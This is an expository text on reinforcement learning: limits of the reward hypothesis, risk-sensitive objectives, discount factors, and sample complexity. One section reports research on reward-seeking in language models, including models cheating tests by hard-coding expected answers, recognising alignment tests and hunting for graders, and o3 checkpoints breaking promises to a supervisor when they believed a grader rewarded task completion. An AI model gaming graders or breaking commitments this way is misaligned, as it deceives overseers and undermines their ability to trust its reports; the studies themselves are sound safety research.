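Hardly anyone objects to transitivity as a condition on goals, though people's choices sometimes violate it. Completeness is more contentious. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions the field has relied on too readily. They point out that abstract values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. They quote the philosopher Ruth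 Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

A designer can't represent such cases by giving both options the same reward, because equal rewards express indifference. If someone is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a good coffee to the breakfast should make them prefer the breakfast. If they still can't choose, no pair of numbers describes their attitude. A robot has to do something, so its designer may need to pick numbers anyway. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what they give up by using rewards and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't ask them to stop using rewards.

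The best-known case against independence is a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953. People first choose between one million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of one million removed from each option, so independence requires people who prefer the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too. No assignment of rewards to sums of money makes an expected-reward maximiser choose as these people do.

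Safety limits can violate independence too. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many cans as possible, but at most 0.1 rescues a day on average. Plan A collects 10 cans a day with no rescues. Plan B collects 20 cans with 0.2 rescues, which exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers A. Then suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot works that day. Plan A now averages 5 cans a day, while plan B averages 10 cans and 0.1 rescues, which is within the limit, so the owner prefers B.

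Bowling and colleagues use a similar example against constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping separate cost signals below set limits. They conclude that such objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow, since an owner whose service contract covers one rescue every ten days has a good reason for the limit.

An owner who always puts safety first, and counts cans only to choose between equally safe plans, rejects the continuity axiom. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped that axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one number.

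### A task that no reward function expresses

The fifth axiom excludes goals in which the right action in one place depends on what the agent does in another. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give a simple example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable, one each for left, right, up and down. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward function (one that depends only on the current step) gives these four policies a higher value than all the others.

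Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and can search or wait in each. Its owner wants it to search in exactly one room. Let S₁ be the total discounted reward the robot gets in room 1 if it always searches there, and W₁ the total if it always waits there. S₂ and W₂ are the corresponding totals for room 2. The return of any policy is then one term for room 1 plus one for room 2.

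- Searching only in room 1 must beat waiting in both, so S₁ + W₂ > W₁ + W₂, and therefore S₁ > W₁.
- Searching only in room 2 must beat searching in both, so W₁ + S₂ > S₁ + S₂, and therefore W₁ > S₁.

These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of rewards works.

The problem disappears if the state also records the robot's last action. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot acts differently than it did in the previous room. On the grid, she could reward the agent for repeating its last move. Whether a reward function can express a task therefore depends on what the state contains.

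Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting they tried, and checked every set with a linear program that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

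They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both. This is a problem in an unknown MDP because the designer often doesn't know the transition probabilities any better than the agent does. A reward function that expresses her task in the office she imagined may not express it in the real one.

### What an expectation does with rare disasters

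Even when a reward function does express the owner's goal, the expectation can recommend behaviour that the owner finds alarming. Suppose the robot can take a short cut past a stairwell. The short cut usually earns 2, but in 1% of trips the robot falls and receives −100 instead. A longer route always earns 0.5. The short cut is worth

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.98,

so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it every time. If somebody repairs the robot after each fall, then over 100 trips the probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

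| Falls in 100 trips | Probability | Total reward by the short cut | Total by the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 37% | 98 | 50 |
| 2 or more | 26% | −4 or less | 50 |

The robot's choice is correct by the standard of expected reward, because a 1% chance of losing 100 lowers the expectation exactly as much as a certain loss of 1. The short cut comes out ahead in about 74% of such runs. This may suit an owner who can afford the repairs, but probably not one who chose −100 to represent the robot landing on somebody. A larger penalty could reverse the choice, but under this objective a fixed number of cans would still make up for each fall.

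A risk-sensitive objective gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. One common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a single trip at a level of 5%, the worst outcomes by the short cut are the 1% of trips with a fall and another 4% of ordinary trips, so the CVaR is

[0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 2] / 0.05 = −18.4.

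The longer route has a CVaR of 0.5 at every level. This is higher than the short cut's CVaR at levels below 68%, equal to it at 68%, and lower above that, including at 100%, where CVaR is the ordinary expectation.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. If it is the total reward over 100 trips, the CVaR at 5% is about −152 for the short cut and 50 for the longer route. Adding up the short cut's CVaR for 100 separate trips would instead give −1,840. The two short-cut figures differ so much because a run with several falls still contains many ordinary trips, whereas the sum uses only the worst 5% of outcomes for each trip.

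CVaR has limitations too. If both routes also carried a 5% chance that the building burns down, with a reward of −1,000, their worst 5% of outcomes would be the same, and CVaR at that level would no longer distinguish the short cut from the longer route. This violates independence, because mixing both options with the same third one turns a clear preference into a tie. CVaR also doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet seen the danger. A robot that learns only from its own trips has a 37% chance of making 100 of them without a fall, and its estimate for the short cut would then be 2 under either objective.

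*Three Dogmas* attributes the exclusion of risk-sensitive goals to the independence axiom, while Bowling and colleagues attribute it in their own example to the fifth axiom. In that example, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its mean total reward minus c times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, which scores higher when c exceeds 2. But the agent has to remember the first reward to do this, so if the state omits it, no Markov reward function makes this policy the only optimal one.

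The two diagnoses are compatible. Bowling and colleagues note that if the first reward is added to the state, a reward function can single out the same best policy. But the full ranking by mean and variance still violates independence, because the variance of a mixture isn't the average of the variances. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for checking directly whether a Markov reward can express certain kinds of goals, including risk-sensitive ones.

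### Does the trained agent pursue its reward?

All these results concern which policy scores best. They don't establish what a trained agent is trying to achieve, though people often infer this from them. Saying that training favours policies with high reward is close to describing the algorithm, whereas saying that the resulting agent chooses its actions because they lead to reward is a claim about how the agent works inside. That claim could be false even if the agent scores very well.

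In REINFORCE, the return only scales the change to the weights. Once training is over, the owner can disconnect the counter in the bin and the robot will go on collecting cans. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued from this mechanism that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained with policy gradients. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When the robot picks up a can, these are computations about cans, bins and corridors. The network isn't processing the counter, so the reward doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek it out. If the robot later learns that it could reach into the bin and set the counter to a million, it won't necessarily do so.

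Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is also the only red object, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people are not mainly trying to do that.

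The convergence theorem for Q-learning guarantees that an agent learns the optimal values for whatever the reward is, including reward gained by tampering, only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that never tries tampering with the counter.

In a reply recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for many algorithms. This is plausible for model-based agents. A planner that predicts rewards and picks the plan with the highest total pursues predicted reward, and it would tamper with the counter if its model included that option. A network trained by a model-free method might also learn to plan this way internally, so the training algorithm doesn't determine whether an agent pursues reward.

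Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner's argument. Unlike the robot, which starts out knowing nothing about counters, a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. It may produce thoughts about its grader early on, and if they help it score well, training can strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he still maintains that models which cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code, have found an unintended way to do the task and aren't seeking the reward number for its own sake. A commenter on the post doubted that this distinction is natural, and it is hard to draw when the only task is to make a program output a low number.

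Experiments in 2026 looked for the difference in actual models. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined o3, a reasoning model, during reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more often about how something outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training contained no such tests. It also searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. In at least one test, its reasoning did not get longer overall, so length doesn't explain the increase there. The researchers could not tell from the text of the reasoning why the model acted as it did.

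Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed their behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, it is putting the grader's criteria ahead of the users' preferences. The two must conflict because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that users prefer it too.

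They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

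| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so the main change is the fall to 9%. The model was able to keep its promise, and mostly did once it believed the grader would reward it for doing so.

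This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, which Turner's original argument gave little reason to expect. But it comes from a single training run, and from checkpoints without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. It also falls short of the test in Turner's own definition, that an agent reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, because a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task.

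One transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, comes closer. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The experiments also don't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to find out by asking the model, because almost any question about reward leads it to speculate at length about what the questioner really wants. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as a grader is watching and has power over the model. The behaviour differs when the grader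 loses that power, because a model that sought approval only as a means then has no reason to keep earning it.

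## How does the discount factor change which behaviour is best?

Two robots with the same rewards in the same office can have different best policies if their designers chose different discount factors. The return depends on the discount factor γ as well as the rewards, so γ is part of the objective. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows this with an agent that can go left or right and then return to its starting state. Going left gives a reward of 1, then 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0, then 2 on the way back. The larger reward comes one step later, so a round to the right is worth 2γ and a round to the left is worth 1. The agent should go right at γ = 0.9 and left at γ = 0, and both choices are equally good at γ = 0.5.

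More training wouldn't change these answers. An agent with γ = 0.3 that always goes left has solved its problem correctly, and if its designer wanted it to get the reward of 2, the designer chose the wrong γ. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, says that γ should ideally come from the task, although developers of deep networks often lower it just to make training more stable.

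### How fast the weights shrink

A reward that arrives k steps after the next one has a weight of γᵏ. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. A weight halves every ln 0.5 / ln γ steps, the half-life.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight 10 steps later | Weight 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
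| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten rewards have 65 percent of the total weight, and all later rewards share the other 35 percent. A late reward can still determine which behaviour is best if it is large enough. Suppose an agent can have 1 now or 10 after k more steps. Waiting is better as long as 10γᵏ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9 this holds for up to 21 steps, when the late reward is worth 1.09, and fails at 22, when it is worth 0.98. At γ = 0.99 the agent should wait for up to 229 steps, and at γ = 0.5 for only 3.

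The longest wait worth accepting grows slowly with the size of the late reward. If that reward is 100 instead of 10, the agent with γ = 0.9 should wait for up to 43 steps, which is only 22 more.

### The robot with a low battery

The can-collecting robot faces a similar choice when its battery is low. It can wait for ever at 1 per step, or recharge for 0 and then go searching. Recharging therefore costs it 1 now. Afterwards, each search brings 2, which is 1 more than waiting, until the battery drops to low again. The robot is certain to make the first search, makes a second with probability 0.8, a third with probability 0.64, and so on. The discounted gain from one recharge is

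γ + 0.8γ² + 0.64γ³ + … = γ/(1 − 0.8γ).

The gain is greater than the cost of 1 when γ > 1 − 0.8γ, or when γ is above 5/9 (about 0.556). At γ = 0.9 the gain is 3.2. Below 5/9 the gain is smaller than the cost, so the best policy at low charge is to wait for ever.

The Bellman equation gives the same threshold. If the robot always recharges at low charge and searches at high charge, then

V(low) = 2γ / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)],

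whereas always waiting at low charge is worth 1/(1−γ).

| γ | V(low) if it always waits there | V(low) if it always recharges there | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.82 | wait |
| 5/9 | 2.25 | 2.25 | equal |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.68 | recharge |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15.25 | recharge |
| 0.99 | 100 | 165.28 | recharge |

The other choices don't depend on γ. Searching is always best at high charge, and at γ = 0.9 it gives the V(high) of 16.95 calculated earlier. At low charge it is never best, because it has the same expected reward as recharging, 0, but gets the robot to high charge only 40 percent of the time.

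So a robot with γ = 0.5 should search until its battery first drops and then stand still permanently. From then on it collects 1 can per step, whereas a robot that recharges collects 10 cans in six steps on average, or 1.67 per step. The policy is optimal for the robot's objective, though an observer might suspect a bug in the learning code.

The threshold also depends on the environment. If the battery dropped after half of all searches instead of a fifth, the gain would be γ/(1 − 0.5γ) and the threshold would be 2/3. A robot with γ = 0.6 should therefore recharge in a building where the battery drops after a fifth of searches, but wait in one where it drops after half. In an unknown MDP, the designer may not know in advance whether her γ is above or below such a threshold.

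### γ as the chance that the interaction continues

The same weights also arise without any preference for early rewards. Suppose all rewards count equally, but after each step somebody switches the robot off for good with probability 1 − γ. The robot gets the reward k steps after the next one only if it is still running by then, which has probability γᵏ. Its expected undiscounted total therefore equals the expected discounted return, and the effective horizon is the expected number of rewards it receives. A robot with a 10 percent chance of being switched off after each step should behave just like one that is never switched off but discounts rewards with γ = 0.9.

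On this reading, it makes sense for the robot to stand still if the chance of a switch-off is more than 4/9 per step, because it would reach the charger too rarely to make the trip worthwhile. But the reading only works for endings the agent cannot influence. The chance of falling down the stairwell depends on the robot's route, so it belongs in the transition probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes this in continuous time. If a reward becomes unavailable at a constant hazard rate λ, the probability that it is still available at time t is e^(−λt). This is ordinary exponential discounting, and γ = 0.9 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.105 per step.

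The result changes if the agent doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in a careless office, where it survives each step with probability 0.5, or a careful one, where it survives with probability 0.99. Its chance of surviving the first step is 0.745, so a delay of one step reduces a reward's weight by about a quarter. Between the tenth and eleventh steps the weight falls by only about 1 percent, because a robot still running after ten steps is almost certainly in the careful office. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites a 1998 result by Sozou for a range of possible hazard rates. If the agent's belief about the hazard rate is an exponential distribution with mean k, the average survival curve is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

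### Plans that stay the same as time passes

Exponential and hyperbolic weights lead to different behaviour when an agent can reconsider its plans. Suppose the robot will pass a spot with 10 cans and, two steps further on, a spot with 15, but can only stop at one of them. With exponential discounting, the two options are worth 10γᵐ and 15γᵐ⁺² when the robot is m steps from the first spot. Dividing both by γᵐ leaves 10 and 15γ², so the robot prefers the same option at every distance. With γ = 0.9, these values are 10 and 12.15, so the robot plans to go on to the 15 cans and still does so when it reaches the first spot.

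With hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t), the comparison depends on the distance:

| Steps to the first spot | 10 cans, hyperbolic | 15 cans, hyperbolic | 10 cans, γ = 0.9 | 15 cans, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.15 |

Ten steps from the first spot, the hyperbolic robot plans to go past it to the 15 cans. Three steps away it is indifferent, and at the first spot it stops for the 10. It drops its plan even though the cans are where it expected them. Psychologists and economists use hyperbolic discounting to describe people who also abandon their plans, for instance by repeatedly planning to start saving next month and then putting it off.

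Exponential discounting is the only weighting by delay that rules out such reversals. Suppose one extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.8 when the reward is near and by 0.9 when it is far off, and an agent must choose between 85 and, one step later, 100. From far off, the agent compares 85 with 90 and plans to wait, but close up it compares 85 with 80 and takes the 85. Whenever two of these multipliers differ, some pair of rewards has a ratio between them and produces a reversal. To prevent every reversal, each extra step must multiply the weight by the same number, so the weight after k steps is that number to the power k.

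This is also why an agent can calculate backwards with Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The best way to continue from the next step is the same whether the agent works it out now or when it gets there.

An unknown hazard does not by itself justify a reversal. Suppose a robot starts with hyperbolic weights because it doesn't know its hazard. Once it has survived the ten steps to the first spot, it should think the hazard is probably low. Its chance of surviving two more steps is 1/13 divided by 1/11, or about 0.85, so the 15 cans are worth 12.7 and it keeps to its plan. The reversal in the table happens only if the robot applies its original weights afresh at every step, ignoring the evidence from its survival.

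### Harm that comes late

Discounting shrinks harms as well as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −100 that comes 200 steps later counts as −100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about −13. At γ = 0.999 it counts as about −82, and at γ = 0.9 it is too small to affect any decision.

Suppose the robot can squeeze behind a sink and collect 20 extra cans at once, but this loosens a pipe. After 200 steps, the pipe floods the floor below, for a reward of −100. Without discounting, going behind the sink is worth 20 − 100 = −80. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 20 − 13.4 = 6.6, so the best policy is to go behind the sink. The same is true for any flood that comes at least 161 steps later. A designer who knew the delay could scale up the penalty to offset the discounting, but in an unknown MDP the designer often doesn't know it.

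Interpreting γ as a survival probability doesn't justify this result. Under that interpretation, there is an 87 percent chance that somebody will have switched the robot off before the flood. That affects which rewards it will be there to receive, but the pipe bursts and the people on the floor below get wet whether or not the robot is still running.

The weight of the flood also depends on how long each step lasts, not just on γ. If the robot makes decisions twice as often, the same flood comes after 400 steps, and with γ still at 0.99 it counts as only −1.8. To keep its weight the same, the designer has to raise γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995.

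Discounting also gives an agent a reason to postpone harm. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. If the only reward is −1 when the pole falls, and it falls at step K, the return is −γᴷ⁻¹. The agent should therefore keep the pole up for as long as possible, as the designer intends. Without discounting, a fall would count as −1 whenever it happened, so if the pole was bound to fall eventually, the agent would have no reason to delay it. But at γ = 0.9, a fall at step 50 counts as −0.006 and one at step 100 as −0.00003, and an agent with noisy estimates can easily miss such a small difference. In the case of the loose pipe, delaying the flood is much worse than repairing the pipe. At γ = 0.99, tape that holds for another 69 steps halves the flood's weight in the return, but the flood does just as much damage when it comes.

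### Short and long answers

When rewards are positive, discounting favours behaviour that reaches them sooner. Another exercise in the same chapter describes a robot that gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Its designer sees no improvement, because every escape gives a return of 1, however long it takes.

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1. If a correct answer earns 1 at the end, an answer of 1,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 200 with γ = 1. With γ = 0.999 per token, the long answer would be worth about 0.37 and the short one 0.82. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so discounting doesn't directly favour short wrong answers over long ones. Yang and colleagues describe using discounting to control length as largely unexplored.

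Discounting risks making the model give up accuracy to save tokens. Suppose it can reason for 200 tokens and be right 80 percent of the time, or for 1,000 tokens and be right 90 percent of the time. The longer method has the higher expected return only if γ is above about 0.99985. At γ = 0.9999, the expected return is 0.81 for the longer method and 0.78 for the shorter one, but at γ = 0.999 it is 0.33 for the longer method and 0.65 for the shorter one.

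Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this trade-off. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones, then for γ close to 1 the expected return is approximately

p − (1 − γ) p (L − 1).

As γ approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length. Length then matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, some γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for this to hold. Their result relies on Blackwell optimality, which means optimality for every γ sufficiently near 1.

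They then trained several models on mathematics problems with GRPO. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding those in the final answer. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. Including the final answer's tokens in K lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by about 0.5 to 1 percent, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

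| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

On GSM8K, answers became 22 percent shorter for Qwen and 13 percent shorter for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. On MATH, a harder set, both models' answers became about 22 percent shorter. A larger model, Phi-4, shortened its answers by 33 to 43 percent on four other tests. Its accuracy rose on three of them and fell by about one point on the fourth.

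Accuracy stayed the same partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and dataset, they tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. So the experiment shows that a suitable γ existed in these cases and that developers can find it by testing values. In separate runs on GSM8K with a small Qwen3 model, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy.

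The pressure towards short answers can be strong even when γ is very close to 1. When GRPO compares two correct answers of different lengths, neither has an advantage at γ = 1, but any γ below 1 gives the shorter one a positive advantage and the longer one a negative advantage. If the method also divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, these advantages are as large as if the shorter answer were right and the longer one wrong. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model can collapse under discounting, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To slow the collapse, they penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

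### Discounting by the turn

When a model acts over several turns, for example by calling tools or playing a game, designers can discount per turn instead of per token. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each wrong guess, the game reports whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. If the only reward is 1 for the right number and turns are unlimited, counting up from 1 is as good at γ = 1 as binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. At γ = 0.9, counting up is worth 0.20 and binary search is worth 0.67.

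In the experiment, lower values of γ reduced the average number of guesses towards log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum. Because some guesses are right early, a perfect binary search averages slightly fewer, 4.86, and it never needs more than six. Liu and colleagues regard this incentive to finish sooner as incompatible with GRPO, which usually treats a whole multi-turn interaction as one action and so has no later steps to discount. But GRPO can still be used with discounting if the discount is put into the final reward, as Ayoub and colleagues did.

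Discounting can harm performance on real tasks because they differ in how many turns they need, whereas in the guessing game one efficient strategy suits every hidden number. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications in which an agent carries out requests such as changing an alarm. The agents earned a reward for completing the task and smaller rewards for each part they got right along the way. The table gives the percentage of test tasks they completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

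| Model size | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 68.5 ± 2.5 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 68.2 ± 5.7 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 ± 0.9 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |

The gap for the smallest model is about the size of the variation between runs, but the gaps for the other two models are larger. Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, success on turn 15 gives the first turn a credit of 0.49, while success on turn 30 gives it only 0.23. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the shortest one almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Runs with discounting were 9 percent shorter than runs with ordinary GRPO for the smallest model and 20 percent shorter for the middle one. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, where the missing turns were needed.

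Completion rate is an undiscounted measure, but an agent trained with γ = 0.95 is trained to maximise discounted reward. Under that objective, a quick attempt that sometimes fails can be better than a slow one that nearly always succeeds, so the agent may have lost some tasks by behaving optimally. Ma and colleagues also tested only one value below 1, whereas Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that preserved accuracy. A milder discount, such as 0.99 per turn, might have shortened the runs with fewer lost tasks.

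## Why discount at all, and what are the alternatives?

Discounting can make a robot stand still for ever or an agent postpone a flood instead of preventing it, and in the AppWorld experiments it made language models fail tasks they could otherwise have completed. Designers still discount, mainly because it makes optimal values easy to compute and good policies easier to learn. But for tasks that never end, some researchers regard discounting as a mistake and want agents to maximise the average reward per step instead.

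### Why repeated updates settle down

A discount keeps the return finite even if the task never ends. It also guarantees that repeated Bellman updates converge to the optimal values from any starting guess.

Take two guesses, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state, and put each into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. For a given state and action, both calculations use the same rewards and transition probabilities, so the results differ only by γ times an average of the differences between V(s′) and W(s′). That is at most γd. If no action's value differs by more than γd, the highest values can't differ by more than γd either. With TV for the result of updating V,

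maxₛ |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |V(s) − W(s)|.

An update with this property is a contraction when γ is below 1. If W solves the equation, the update leaves it unchanged, so each sweep multiplies V's largest error by at most γ. The equation can't have two solutions, because the update would have to leave both unchanged and bring them closer together.

A planner needs at most 22 sweeps to cut the error to a tenth at γ = 0.9, 230 at γ = 0.99 and 2,302 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, no number of sweeps is guaranteed to be enough. For the can-collecting robot, if the planner starts from zero and doesn't discount, the value of the high-battery state is 2, 3.8, 5.44 and 7.11 after the first four sweeps, then rises by about 1.67 per sweep without limit.

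### What a longer horizon costs in data

In an unknown MDP, a high γ also requires more samples. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, worked out how many in a simple setting. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner knows them, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. A simulator supplies the same number of samples for every pair of state and action. The learner estimates a model from these samples and plans in it, as the robot did after its ten low-battery searches. It wants a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum in every state, with a probability of failure of at most δ. With S states and A actions, the total number of samples it needs is proportional to

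SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) × log(SA/δ).

The number of samples needed per state-action pair, n, grows with 1/(1−γ)³ because the value of the next state can't vary widely at every step. The discounted variances of the single steps add up to the variance of the whole return, which limits how large they can be on average. A rough calculation that ignores this limit gives a fourth power. Values can be as high as 1/(1−γ), so the estimated average value of the next state can be wrong by about 1/(1−γ) divided by √n. This error recurs over the effective horizon, which multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ), so n would have to grow with 1/(1−γ)⁴.

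Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,000 if ε stays the same. But the largest possible return also rises from 10 to 100, so an error of 1 falls from 10 percent of that maximum to 1 percent. If the designer accepts an error of 10 percent in both cases, ε grows tenfold and the agent needs only 10 times as many samples.

Earlier analyses of this method held only for small enough ε or contained extra logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen removed both limitations. They also proved a matching lower bound, after finding gaps in the proof of a lower bound from 2013. We now know how the number of samples grows, but not how many are needed, because the constant in the upper bound is nearly 100 million times the constant in the lower bound. A designer therefore can't use the formula to decide how many samples to collect.

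The lower bound also applies only to learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. A learner that adapts could concentrate on the pairs it is unsure about, and the upper and lower bounds for such learners don't quite match yet. The can collector, which has no simulator, must also explore to reach the states it wants to sample. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) surveys these harder settings and describes the limits for MDPs small enough for a table as settled "in several major, though not all" models. Model-based methods can reach the best possible rates whether they use a simulator, explore, or learn from old data. Standard versions of Q-learning need more samples than necessary in some cases, and it remains open whether any model-free method can always match the model-based ones with less memory.

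### Training with a shorter horizon than the true one

A designer who cares about the distant future may still get a better policy by training with a lower γ than she uses to evaluate it. Suppose the robot must choose between two floors and stay on the chosen floor forever. It will find one can on the way to the first floor and none on the way to the second. From a few trial visits, it has estimated how many cans it would find per step on each floor. The designer evaluates its choice using γ = 0.99.

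If the floors really yield the same number of cans per step, the first is better by one can. But the robot multiplies the estimated difference between the floors by γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so an error of just over 0.01 cans per step is enough to make it choose the second floor. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is only 9, and the error would have to be just over 0.11. If the second floor really yields 0.05 more cans per step, the difference is worth 4.95 cans at γ = 0.99, so the second floor is better. A robot that plans with γ = 0.9 values this difference at only 0.45 cans and wrongly picks the first floor, even if its estimates are perfect.

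The next table shows how often the robot picks the better floor, if the error in the estimated difference follows a normal distribution.

| True extra yield of the second floor | Standard error of the estimate | Right choice, planning with γ = 0.9 | Right choice, planning with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 87% | 54% |
| 0 | 0.01 | almost always | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 27% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | almost never | almost always |

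A lower γ makes the robot less sensitive to noise but biases it against late rewards. More data reduces the noise but not the bias.

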